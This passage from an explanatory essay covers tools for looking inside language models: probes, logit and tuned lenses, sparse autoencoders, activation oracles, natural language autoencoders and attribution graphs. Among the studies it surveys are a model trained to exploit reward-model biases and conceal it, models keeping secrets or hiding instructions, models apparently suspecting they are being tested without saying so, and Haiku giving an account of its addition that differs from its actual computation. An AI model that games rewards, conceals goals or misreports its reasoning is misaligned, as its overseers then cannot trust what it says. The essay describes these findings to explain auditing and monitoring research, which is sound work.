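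In one test, Qin and colleagues had a model write an answer, then gave the finished text to a fresh copy of the program and compared the logits at each position. This closely resembles what a researcher does to look inside a past conversation. In vLLM's default mode, the logits from Llama 3.1 8B matched at only 53 of 384 positions. The test counts even a difference in the last bit as a mismatch, so most of the replayed logits could still be close enough for many purposes. But where two tokens are nearly tied, the replay may favor a different token than the original run did.

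Qin and colleagues also built their own serving program, Vosti, which uses the same kernels regardless of load. They used a computer to prove that a request's logits depend only on its text, given stated assumptions about the compiler and other parts. In tests, Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang. DeepSeek's engineers similarly used kernels for V4 that give the same bits at any batch size in both training and serving, partly to help with debugging.

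A researcher who runs one prompt alone on one machine, with the same software each time, can normally repeat a run as exactly as a programmer on the 650 could. A fault that appeared once on a busy server is harder to reproduce, because the operator would have to recreate the load and cache contents from that moment.

### Faults that stepping finds

Stepping works well on a neural network when the fault is in the code that runs it. One common symptom is NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer gives for an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. Nearly any arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, so one bad value early in the pass can ruin the whole output. The engineer checks each layer in turn to find the first one where a NaN appears. Dietz and colleagues use a tool called Comgra similarly to trace values that are valid but suspiciously large. They compare the value at each point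 with the average and spread for other inputs, working backwards until the values look normal. They found a bug in one of their own networks that had slowed its training but not stopped it from learning, and they doubt they would have noticed it without Comgra.

A more general method is to run the same input through a second version of the program that the engineer trusts. Like the planning chart on the 650, this reference version gives an expected value for every step. If the two versions agree after layer 63 of 126 but not at the end, the fault is in the second half. Halving the range this way finds the layer in at most seven comparisons, and the engineer then compares the operations within it. Because of rounding, the two versions rarely match to the last bit, so the engineer must decide how large a difference to tolerate. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* includes a check of this type,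 which recomputes the residual stream from the separate outputs of the blocks. On two models, the result agreed with the models' own values to within 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The faults overlapped in August and September 2025 and sometimes made Claude's answers worse.

One was a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Stepping through the forward pass would probably not have found the cause, because the mistake happened before the pass began. Comparing two servers might have shown that they gave different numbers for the same prompt, but a log of which server handled each request would have been more useful.

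Another fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some answers to English questions. Stepping suits this fault well because the wrong probability is visible at the end of the pass. An engineer who could reproduce it would compare the affected server with a working one and look for the first operation where their results differ.

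The last fault was in the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. Before picking a token, the program has to find the most probable ones, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. With certain batch sizes and settings, the compiled version returned completely wrong results. An earlier workaround had hidden the problem until engineers removed it in August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. In principle, this is the easiest of the three faults to catch by stepping, since anyone can check whether the tokens returned are really the ones with the highest probabilities. But the bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Halting the program to look might therefore have hidden the fault, a risk the 650's operator didn't face when turning the display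 switch.

Other obstacles were outside the model. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly "because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the postmortem, as quoted by Willison (2025). Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, so they often lacked the inputs they needed to rerun. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) includes a comment by Mike Hearn, who noticed that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its outputs. The test reproduces the fault, but the reader has to know the correct output to recognize it.

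Some faults lie outside the model's code. When users complained in the spring of 2026 that Claude had got worse at programming, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in Claude Code and related products, and found that the software running the model was unaffected. An engineer stepping through the forward pass would therefore have seen every layer working correctly.

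### The interpreter and the program

In each of these cases, engineers could say what the code was supposed to do because people had designed it. That code resembles an interpreter, a program that reads another program and carries it out. Single-stepping an interpreter shows its loop, which fetches the next instruction, looks up its meaning, executes it, and repeats. The loop is the same whether the interpreted program calculates wages or plays chess.

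The forward pass corresponds to the loop, and the weights to the program. If an engineer replaced all of Llama's weights with random numbers, the code would carry out the same 1,135 matrix multiplications in the same order and produce nonsense. An engineer could also check every multiplication in the real model and still not know why it gave the wrong birthplace for a physicist, because the multiplications are correct even when the answer is wrong.

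The comparison is imperfect because Llama has no equivalent of a program's current line. An interpreter works on one instruction at a time, so a debugger can show which line is running. Each pass through Llama uses all 405 billion weights, and millions of them act together even within a layer.

Debuggers for LISP and FORTRAN could show users their own statements and variable names because a programmer had typed them. A model's weights come from training, which makes a very large number of small adjustments, each slightly improving the model's predictions on some text. The TransformerLens documentation, written when GPT-3 was a leading model, describes such systems as programs that speak English although "we have no idea how they work". Researchers have learned a good deal since then, but they have had to work it out from the numbers because no one wrote source code for the model's learned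 behavior.

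## What do the numbers at a stopped point mean?

A programmer who displayed location 0053 on the IBM 650 and saw 133 knew from the planning chart that the number was C. A researcher who halts Llama 3.1 405B after layer 63 can read 16,384 numbers for each token just as exactly. These numbers are activations, which the model computes during the forward pass, and nobody chose what any of them should represent. Researchers have to work out what they mean afterwards by comparing activations from many texts.

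The simplest way to find out what a number means is to watch it while the input changes. This would have worked on the 650, where a patient person who had lost the chart could have noticed that location 0053 always matched one particular number on the input cards. But in a neural network, a single number often rises for texts that seem to have nothing in common. The best-known explanation is superposition.

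### Three features in two numbers

A feature is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as "this text is in French". Superposition means storing more features than the space has dimensions, so that features share the same numbers. The smallest example stores three features in two numbers. The features are three arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, with coordinates (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866).

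When a feature is active, the model adds that feature's arrow to the activation. To test for the feature, a researcher multiplies the activation and the arrow coordinate by coordinate and adds the results, which gives their dot product.

| Active features | Activation | Reading for first | Reading for second | Reading for third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
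| Second | (−0.5, 0.866) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither coordinate is a variable in the 650's sense. The first coordinate is 1 when the first feature is active alone and 0.5 when the second joins it. A value of −0.5 could come from either the second or the third feature. The readings along the arrows are more useful because, when one or two features are active, only those features have positive readings, although with two the readings are half the true strengths. With all three active, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as if none were, so the scheme works only while few features are active at once.

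Llama's residual stream has much more room because it has 16,384 dimensions. Two arrows pointing in random directions there typically have a dot product of about 1/√16,384, or 0.008, in size, compared with 0.5 in the plane. A model could therefore store far more than 16,384 features with little interference, if only a small share are active on any one token.

Researchers disagree about how much real models rely on superposition. Early evidence for it came from neurons, the individual numbers in the longer list that each feed-forward block computes. One neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread such examples, and that most neurons in modern models make sense without untangling. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron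 "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the other 2–4%. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model.

As Cammarata acknowledges, the new estimate depends on what counts as one job and whether weak responses count. It also concerns neurons, not the residual stream. The program applies its fixed curve to each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to produce individually meaningful neurons. But the program mostly multiplies the residual stream by whole matrices, so a feature spread over thousands of numbers works about as well as one stored in a single number. Even if Cammarata is right, a researcher looking at the stream after layer 63 still needs a way to interpret combinations of numbers.

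### Testing for one property with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. To build one for French, a researcher collects texts in French and other languages, labels them, runs each through the model and copies the activation x from the same layer and position each time. A fitting program then looks for a list of weights w and a constant b that make w · x + b positive for the French texts and negative for the rest. The researcher tests the probe on texts that weren't used in the fitting. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a probe as a "freshly fitted linear decoder", where "linear" means that the decoder only computes a weighted sum.

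A probe can work despite superposition because its sum can include every number in the activation. For the first feature in the plane, w = (1, 0) and b = −0.25 would be suitable. The result is 0.75 when only the first feature is active, 0.25 when the second is also active, and −0.75 when only the second is active.

The main weakness of probes is that they can find information the model does not use. The faulty 650 program that subtracted B instead of C similarly left C unused in location 0053 throughout the run. An address stop there would have revealed this. A hook offers no equivalent check, because the next matrix multiplication takes in all the numbers, whether or not they matter. Suppose the next layer multiplies a two-number activation by the weights (1, 0), and the second number is 1 for French and −1 for English. A probe with weights (0, 1) would identify the language every time,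 but changing the second number would not change the layer's result.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has a section on probes detecting correlations rather than causal variables. A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies the label. If all the French examples are news reports, a probe meant to detect French may detect news instead. Researchers check for this by testing the probe on a different kind of text. They also fit the same probe to shuffled labels to see how well it does by memorizing examples. To find out whether the model uses the information, they have to change that information inside the model and see what happens to the output.

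A poor result from a probe is also hard to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, further trained several models on biographies of 100 invented people, which included details such as each person's favorite food. The models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly. In an earlier study with a related set of invented people, linear probes had recovered such details only 25% of the time. The activations may not contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, or the model may not retrieve a person's favorite food until someone asks about it. Karvonen and colleagues' models also scored close to chance on yes-or-no questions, so their knowledge may have been patchy to begin with.

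### Reading a middle layer as a prediction

A probe needs labeled examples and can only test for a property that someone thought of beforehand. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs neither labels nor training. The last step of a forward pass multiplies the residual stream by a matrix W to give every token a score. The lens applies this step to the stream from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. If h is the stream after layer 40, the lens rescales h as usual, computes W · h, and uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. This is reasonable to try because each layer only adds to the stream, so h is a partial sum of the final stream that W normally multiplies. Repeating the calculation after every layer shows how the prediction develops.

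The method fails when a middle layer holds information in directions that later layers have yet to convert. The top tokens may then be meaningless. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues tries to correct for this with a separate matrix A and list b for each layer, so that the scores are W · (A · h + b). Training adjusts A and b to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Like a probe, the fitted lens may use early hints in the stream to predict an answer that the model has not yet computed.

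Both lenses give their results as single tokens. A lens might show "Russian" as a likely token, but it cannot show whether the model is representing the language of the text, the user's nationality or the next word.

Researchers can check a lens reading by comparing it with the model's final output, or by using a model with a secret they already know. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a word such as "moon" but must never say it. Karvonen and colleagues report that, of the earlier methods that use the models' internals, the best on this task were based on the logit lens and found the word 4% of the time. Lens-based methods were also the best of this group on a task where the model follows hidden instructions written in base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, and they were right 52% of the time.

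Researchers are still improving the approach. Anthropic's Jacobian lens (2026) measures how small changes in a middle layer's numbers carry through the rest of the computation, averages the results over many token positions, and uses the average to translate the layer into tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute mostly noise to this average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, makes a separate estimate for each, and learns how much weight to give each estimate, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad clusters. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate values the model uses in its reasoning more reliably than the Jacobian lens, though they present the work as preliminary.

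### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. It is meant to undo superposition, and it does not need labels. For an activation x, the SAE first computes a strength fᵢ for each feature on its list, setting any negative strengths to zero. It then multiplies each feature's arrow by its strength and adds them all up to get x̂, an approximation of x. With every arrow kept at length 1, training in the standard version minimizes

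‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second is a penalty for using features, and the constant λ sets its size. Researchers then collect the passages on which each feature is strongest and name the feature after what those passages have in common. Often they have a language model do this.

The sparsity penalty does not guarantee that the SAE learns the features the model uses. When the first two features in the plane example are active, the activation is (0.5, 0.866). An SAE that has learned the original three arrows can reproduce this exactly by using two of them at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE that has also learned an arrow at 60 degrees can reproduce it with that arrow alone at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. If the first two features often occur together, training will favor the extra arrow, even if the rest of the model handles them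 separately.

SAEs also leave part of the activation unexplained. The remainder, x − x̂, may contain features missing from the list. One way to measure what is missing is to replace x with x̂ and let the model continue. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that doing this at one layer with the best SAEs of the time usually made the model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tended to report the damage as a small rise in prediction error, which he thought made it look minor. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 in a good model is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 in a weak one.

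In 2025, several groups compared SAEs with plain probes. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team used both to detect harmful requests, and the probes did better on kinds of request absent from the training examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on SAE features did not consistently beat probes on raw activations, even with scarce or mislabeled examples, where they had expected SAEs to help. This makes sense when someone can already label what they are looking for, since a probe on raw activations can use the whole activation, including the part an SAE drops. By the end of the year, the DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

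The case for SAEs is that they might find something nobody thought to label. On a third secret-keeping task, in which models had learned the user's gender and denied knowing it, SAE-based techniques were the best of the earlier methods that looked inside the models. They did less well on a harder test in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Those researchers first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and one was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

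The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can show depend heavily on the text used to train it. An AI agent trying to work out the root cause used an SAE trained on ordinary text. The SAE showed it a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model's known biases, and did not reliably raise the agent's success rate. In an earlier study, agents had succeeded with an SAE whose training text included the fictional documents.

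Researchers check a feature's label by testing whether it predicts where the feature will be active in new text. They can also compare the label with the results of other methods, such as probes.

### Asking another model what the numbers mean

The newest methods produce sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues use one as follows:

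1. They run the target model on a prompt and copy its activations from a layer about halfway up.
2. They write a question for the oracle, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and put one placeholder token in front of it for each activation.
3. They start the oracle. After its second layer, the program adds each copied activation to the residual stream at its placeholder, scaled to match the size of the numbers already there.
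4. The oracle finishes its passes and writes an answer.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about instructions the target model had received. In others, it had to give a yes-or-no classification, and in the rest it had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. None of the examples came from models trained to keep secrets. The best oracle still found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the lens-based methods, and scored 59% on the hidden instructions, compared with 52%.

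This training didn't teach the oracles to express doubt, so they often give wrong answers without any sign of uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by 10 points in either direction. When they asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

Correct answers can also mislead, because an oracle might recover the original text from the activations and answer from that, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. If the activations revealed that the text mentioned the capital of France, the oracle could answer "Paris" whether or not the target model had the city's name stored. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), a system with no access to the target's internals did well on a common test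 of such methods. The descriptions also often reflected information stored in the translating model rather than in the target.

A fairer test uses facts that are in the target model's weights but not in its prompt. Karvonen and colleagues gave the target models only the names of the invented people and asked the oracles about the biographies. For the open-weight models, the oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained model used in the same way.

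### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question about it. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can check such a description directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. The method instead tests whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description.

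Both models start as copies of the target. The verbalizer takes in an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs, which the reconstructor turns back into a list of numbers, ĥ. The first stage of training uses another model's summaries of the source texts. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary that goes with each activation, and the reconstructor learns to turn the summary back into the activation. Without this stage, the verbalizer produces nonsense. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and is rewarded for those that give the smallest ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. This fraction was 0.3–0.4 after the first stage and 0.6–0.8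 at the end.

The descriptions have led to some discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Russian came up in the NLA's descriptions well before the model wrote any, and even before any obvious clue in the text. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. In the audit of the misbehaving Haiku, agents with an NLA identified the root cause without seeing any of the training data.

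But reconstruction alone does not show that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. A library's shelf mark likewise identifies a book without describing its contents. Chalnev independently developed a similar method, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this mainly as a sign that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same activations more accurately.

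In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the descriptions from four publicly released NLAs into separate claims and had a language model compare each claim with the source text. The text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims, depending on the NLA, and these claims made up more than half of the wording. When one text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names.

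The same descriptions still contained a lot of information. A language model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Even the false names in the example convey that the text is about someone's real name. Lek and colleagues' test is also limited because it checks claims against the text, not against the model's computation. If a model was planning a rhyme it had not yet written, the test would count an accurate description of that plan as unsupported.

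It is unclear whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three smaller models, unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as reconstruction improved.

Lek and colleagues also identified a flaw in the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows it to "left or right" is correct and rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before, and the verbalizer gets no reward for the information. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the copy could have come from either "up" or "right", the description "left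 or right" shows that it came from "right". On three models, this kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

Another remedy is to reward accuracy directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained for 500 rounds without a language-model judge, then added one for the last 50. The judge rewarded claims it could verify in the text and penalized false ones, and the descriptions became considerably more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that, for six of the Taboo words, an NLA trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B revealed the secret more reliably when given an activation from an early layer.

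In one test, Bazzani and Mossing checked whether the NLA's description could show why a model got a question wrong. They marked the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions and an incorrect one in the next. When the model answered the last question wrongly, they ran it again without the mark to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then tried to determine this from the description alone. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. A programmer on the 650 could not have read that from the lights either, and would have had to change the card and run the program again.

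Because individual claims are unreliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses. They trust broad themes more than names or quotations, and they trust a claim more when it recurs across several tokens. They look for confirmation elsewhere, for example in the training data or in attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE features influence one another.

Some hypotheses concern things no one can observe, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested. For these, the researchers changed the situation and checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. They took 50 tokens from each conversation and flagged the conversation if the description of any of those tokens mentioned a test. This flagged 4% of a sample of real programming sessions and more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10 evaluations, the model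 never mentioned being tested in its written output. Rewriting the prompts to seem more realistic tended to lower the share of conversations flagged.

Reading every token this way takes a lot of compute because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens. A probe needs only one multiplication and one addition per number in the activation.

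Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain a network's mechanisms completely, by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced a shift towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proven difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on these translations. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

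## Do a model's layers follow the steps of an algorithm?

The planning chart for the IBM 650 listed the expected values in order, so a programmer knew what the next halt should show. A researcher who has named a few of a model's activations can use them the same way only if the model's layers produce intermediate results one after another in an order a person can follow, as some models do on some questions.

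### From Dallas to Austin

In the best-known example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". A person would take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model could instead have memorized the answer from similar sentences in its training text, without first identifying Texas.

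Lindsey and colleagues found a group of Texas features that was active while the model computed its answer. To check that the model used them, they changed some features and let the run continue. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named the capital of a different state. Suppressing the features that make the model more likely to name a capital left the Texas features mostly unchanged, and the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. The researchers then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they replaced the Texas features in the original run with the California features from this one, the model answered "Sacramento".

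Texas is an intermediate result, much like the 10000 that appeared in the 650's accumulator before the final answer. But the model also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, and both routes lead toward the same answer. The swap shows that the Texas route is strong enough to decide the outcome, but the model might have answered the original question correctly without it.

### Building the graph

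The researchers found these routes with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing one output token. The graph traces a token back to its causes roughly as Balzer's flowback analysis did for a variable. Balzer could read each value's inputs from a program statement, but a model has no statements, so researchers first have to build a version of it that they can read.

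The main obstacle is the feed-forward block, where it is hard to tell which input features produced which output features. A sparse autoencoder can describe the block's input and output, but each feature involves many neurons, and the block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this in 2024 with transcoders. A transcoder is a second network that learns to predict the block's output from its input, using a few active features from a large list.

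Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their graphs on this idea:

1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the model's feed-forward blocks. The result is the replacement model.
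3. They fitted the replacement model to a single prompt. They copied the attention shares and rescaling factors from the original run and held them fixed, then added an "error node" wherever the transcoder's prediction differed from the true output. On that prompt, the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model.
4. They computed the connections. With attention and rescaling fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum. The contribution of feature s to feature t is the strength of s times a connection weight, or A = aₛ × w.
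5. They pruned the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output through all possible paths and drops the weakest. The default setting removes about nine nodes in ten and gives up around 20% of the behavior explained.
6. They labeled the remaining features, much as researchers label those of a sparse autoencoder, and grouped similar ones by hand. "Texas" in the Dallas example is one of these groups.

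Suppose a Texas feature has strength 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has weight 0.5. It then contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the input of "say Austin". If the other contributions add up to 3, the Texas feature supplies two-fifths of the total. A researcher can follow the largest contributions backwards in this way until they reach the words of the prompt or an error node, which has no inputs to follow.

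### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from that quarter, and even in those examples they thought they had described only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The replacement model is an imperfect copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small 18-layer model, without error nodes, on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Its top prediction matched the original's about half the time. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match, but the two models may still compute them differently. To check, the researchers removed features from the original model and compared the effects on other features with what the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they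 made the same change in both models, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but became quite different over many layers.

Some failures follow from holding attention fixed. One test prompt mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended with "Aunt", and the model correctly continued with "Sally". The graph traced this to the earlier "Sally" but couldn't show the interesting part, which was why attention had picked out that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed the model copying the letter B from the right option, but not how it had identified 1945 as right.

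Other graphs fail because the transcoder lacks suitable features. When the researchers garbled a request for malicious code with odd spelling and capitals, almost every node on the garbled words was an error node. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although their inactivity can matter. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and recognizing a famous name suppresses them. Explaining why the model made up an answer can therefore require explaining why those features were off.

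The cross-layer design has another drawback for anyone who wants to follow the order of a computation, because it shortens the paths. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 links with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the layer-by-layer version had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged this chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model works through that chain, the graph leaves out steps that a researcher halting the model would find.

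*Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical network built to show this problem. The network's true computation took several steps in sequence. The cross-layer transcoder replaced it with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same answers, and the usual penalty for active features encouraged this replacement. The paper also reports preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. The number of links in a graph therefore may not match the number of steps the model takes. The Dallas result is better supported because the swap to Sacramento was an experiment on Haiku itself.

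### Tracing in 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic have since adopted graph tracing. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training cross-layer transcoders.

Much of the recent work is meant to reduce the manual labor. *ADAG* (2026) presents a system that automatically groups the nodes of a graph and describes each group. It builds its graphs from the model's own neurons, so nobody has to train a transcoder first. This fits Cammarata's view that most neurons make sense without untangling. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that takes images as well as text, but human experts still derive the final circuit from each graph.

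Computing time and prompt length remain practical limits. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses graphs to judge whether code written by a small model is correct, and its program skips any prompt longer than 550 characters. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies tracing to image generators. One graph for FLUX.1[dev] took an average of 46 minutes on a single data-center GPU. The researchers also removed one source at a time from the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The median rank correlation was 0.64 for FLUX.1[dev] and 0.57 for another image model.

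### Adding 36 and 59

People learn at school to add 36 and 59 from the right. Six and nine make 15, so they write down 5, carry 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. A researcher writing a planning chart for this sum would expect to find the 5 first, then the carried 1, then the 9.

Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku instead adds the numbers along parallel paths. On one path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". On another, features for the rough size of the two numbers lead to "the sum is near 92". A third path has intermediate precision. The paths then combine to give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5, and no step in this account corresponds to carrying the 1.

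The researchers could disrupt the two paths separately. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the last-digit path failed but the model still got the rough size right, answering 98. The final 8 looks as though the model had added 9 to 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when adding 6 to 6 should have given a number ending in 2, so Ameisen and colleagues warned against reading too much into the exact digits.

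Some of the order is unavoidable, because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two digits being added. A feature's input is a sum of one contribution from each digit. If f(1, 4) is the input for 1 + 4, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3 makes the left side positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. The model needs an intermediate set of features for particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9, before it can represent the sum. A researcher could predict this step from the design of the network, but not from the way people add.

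Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its explanation described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph for its answer contained the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Someone who used the explanation as a planning chart would look for a carried 1 that never appears, and might conclude that the model had made a mistake. A 650 programmer might have concluded the same about a program on seeing zeros in the wrong half of the accumulator.

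The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in unexpected contexts. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where one measurement began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. In a list of academic references, it helped predict the year 1995 from a journal's volume number, 36. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Because the model uses the feature in such different contexts, it resembles a subroutine that many parts of a program can use. A researcher who sees that the feature is active can tell which digits the model is adding, but not what the sum is for.

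### A rhyme chosen a line ahead

A model writes one token per pass, but the order of its tokens may not match the order of its decisions. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

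When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line leading up to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and the line ended in the added word 70% of the time. In one poem, they made this kind of change at each token in turn, and only the change at the line break affected the rhyme. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The model produced "like", for example, partly because it could lead to a comparison with a rabbit.

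The model selected "rabbit" at the beginning of the line, but someone watching the tokens appear would think it did so at the end. Ordinary programs also keep values in memory until they are needed. On the 650, C stayed in location 0053 for two instructions. The programmer could find it there by using the planning chart, but a researcher has to know to look for a rhyme at a line break. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacked features for the other words.

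### Eight bits in three layers

The Dallas, addition and rhyme examples all come from one model. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to expect transformers in general to depart from the order of a program's steps.

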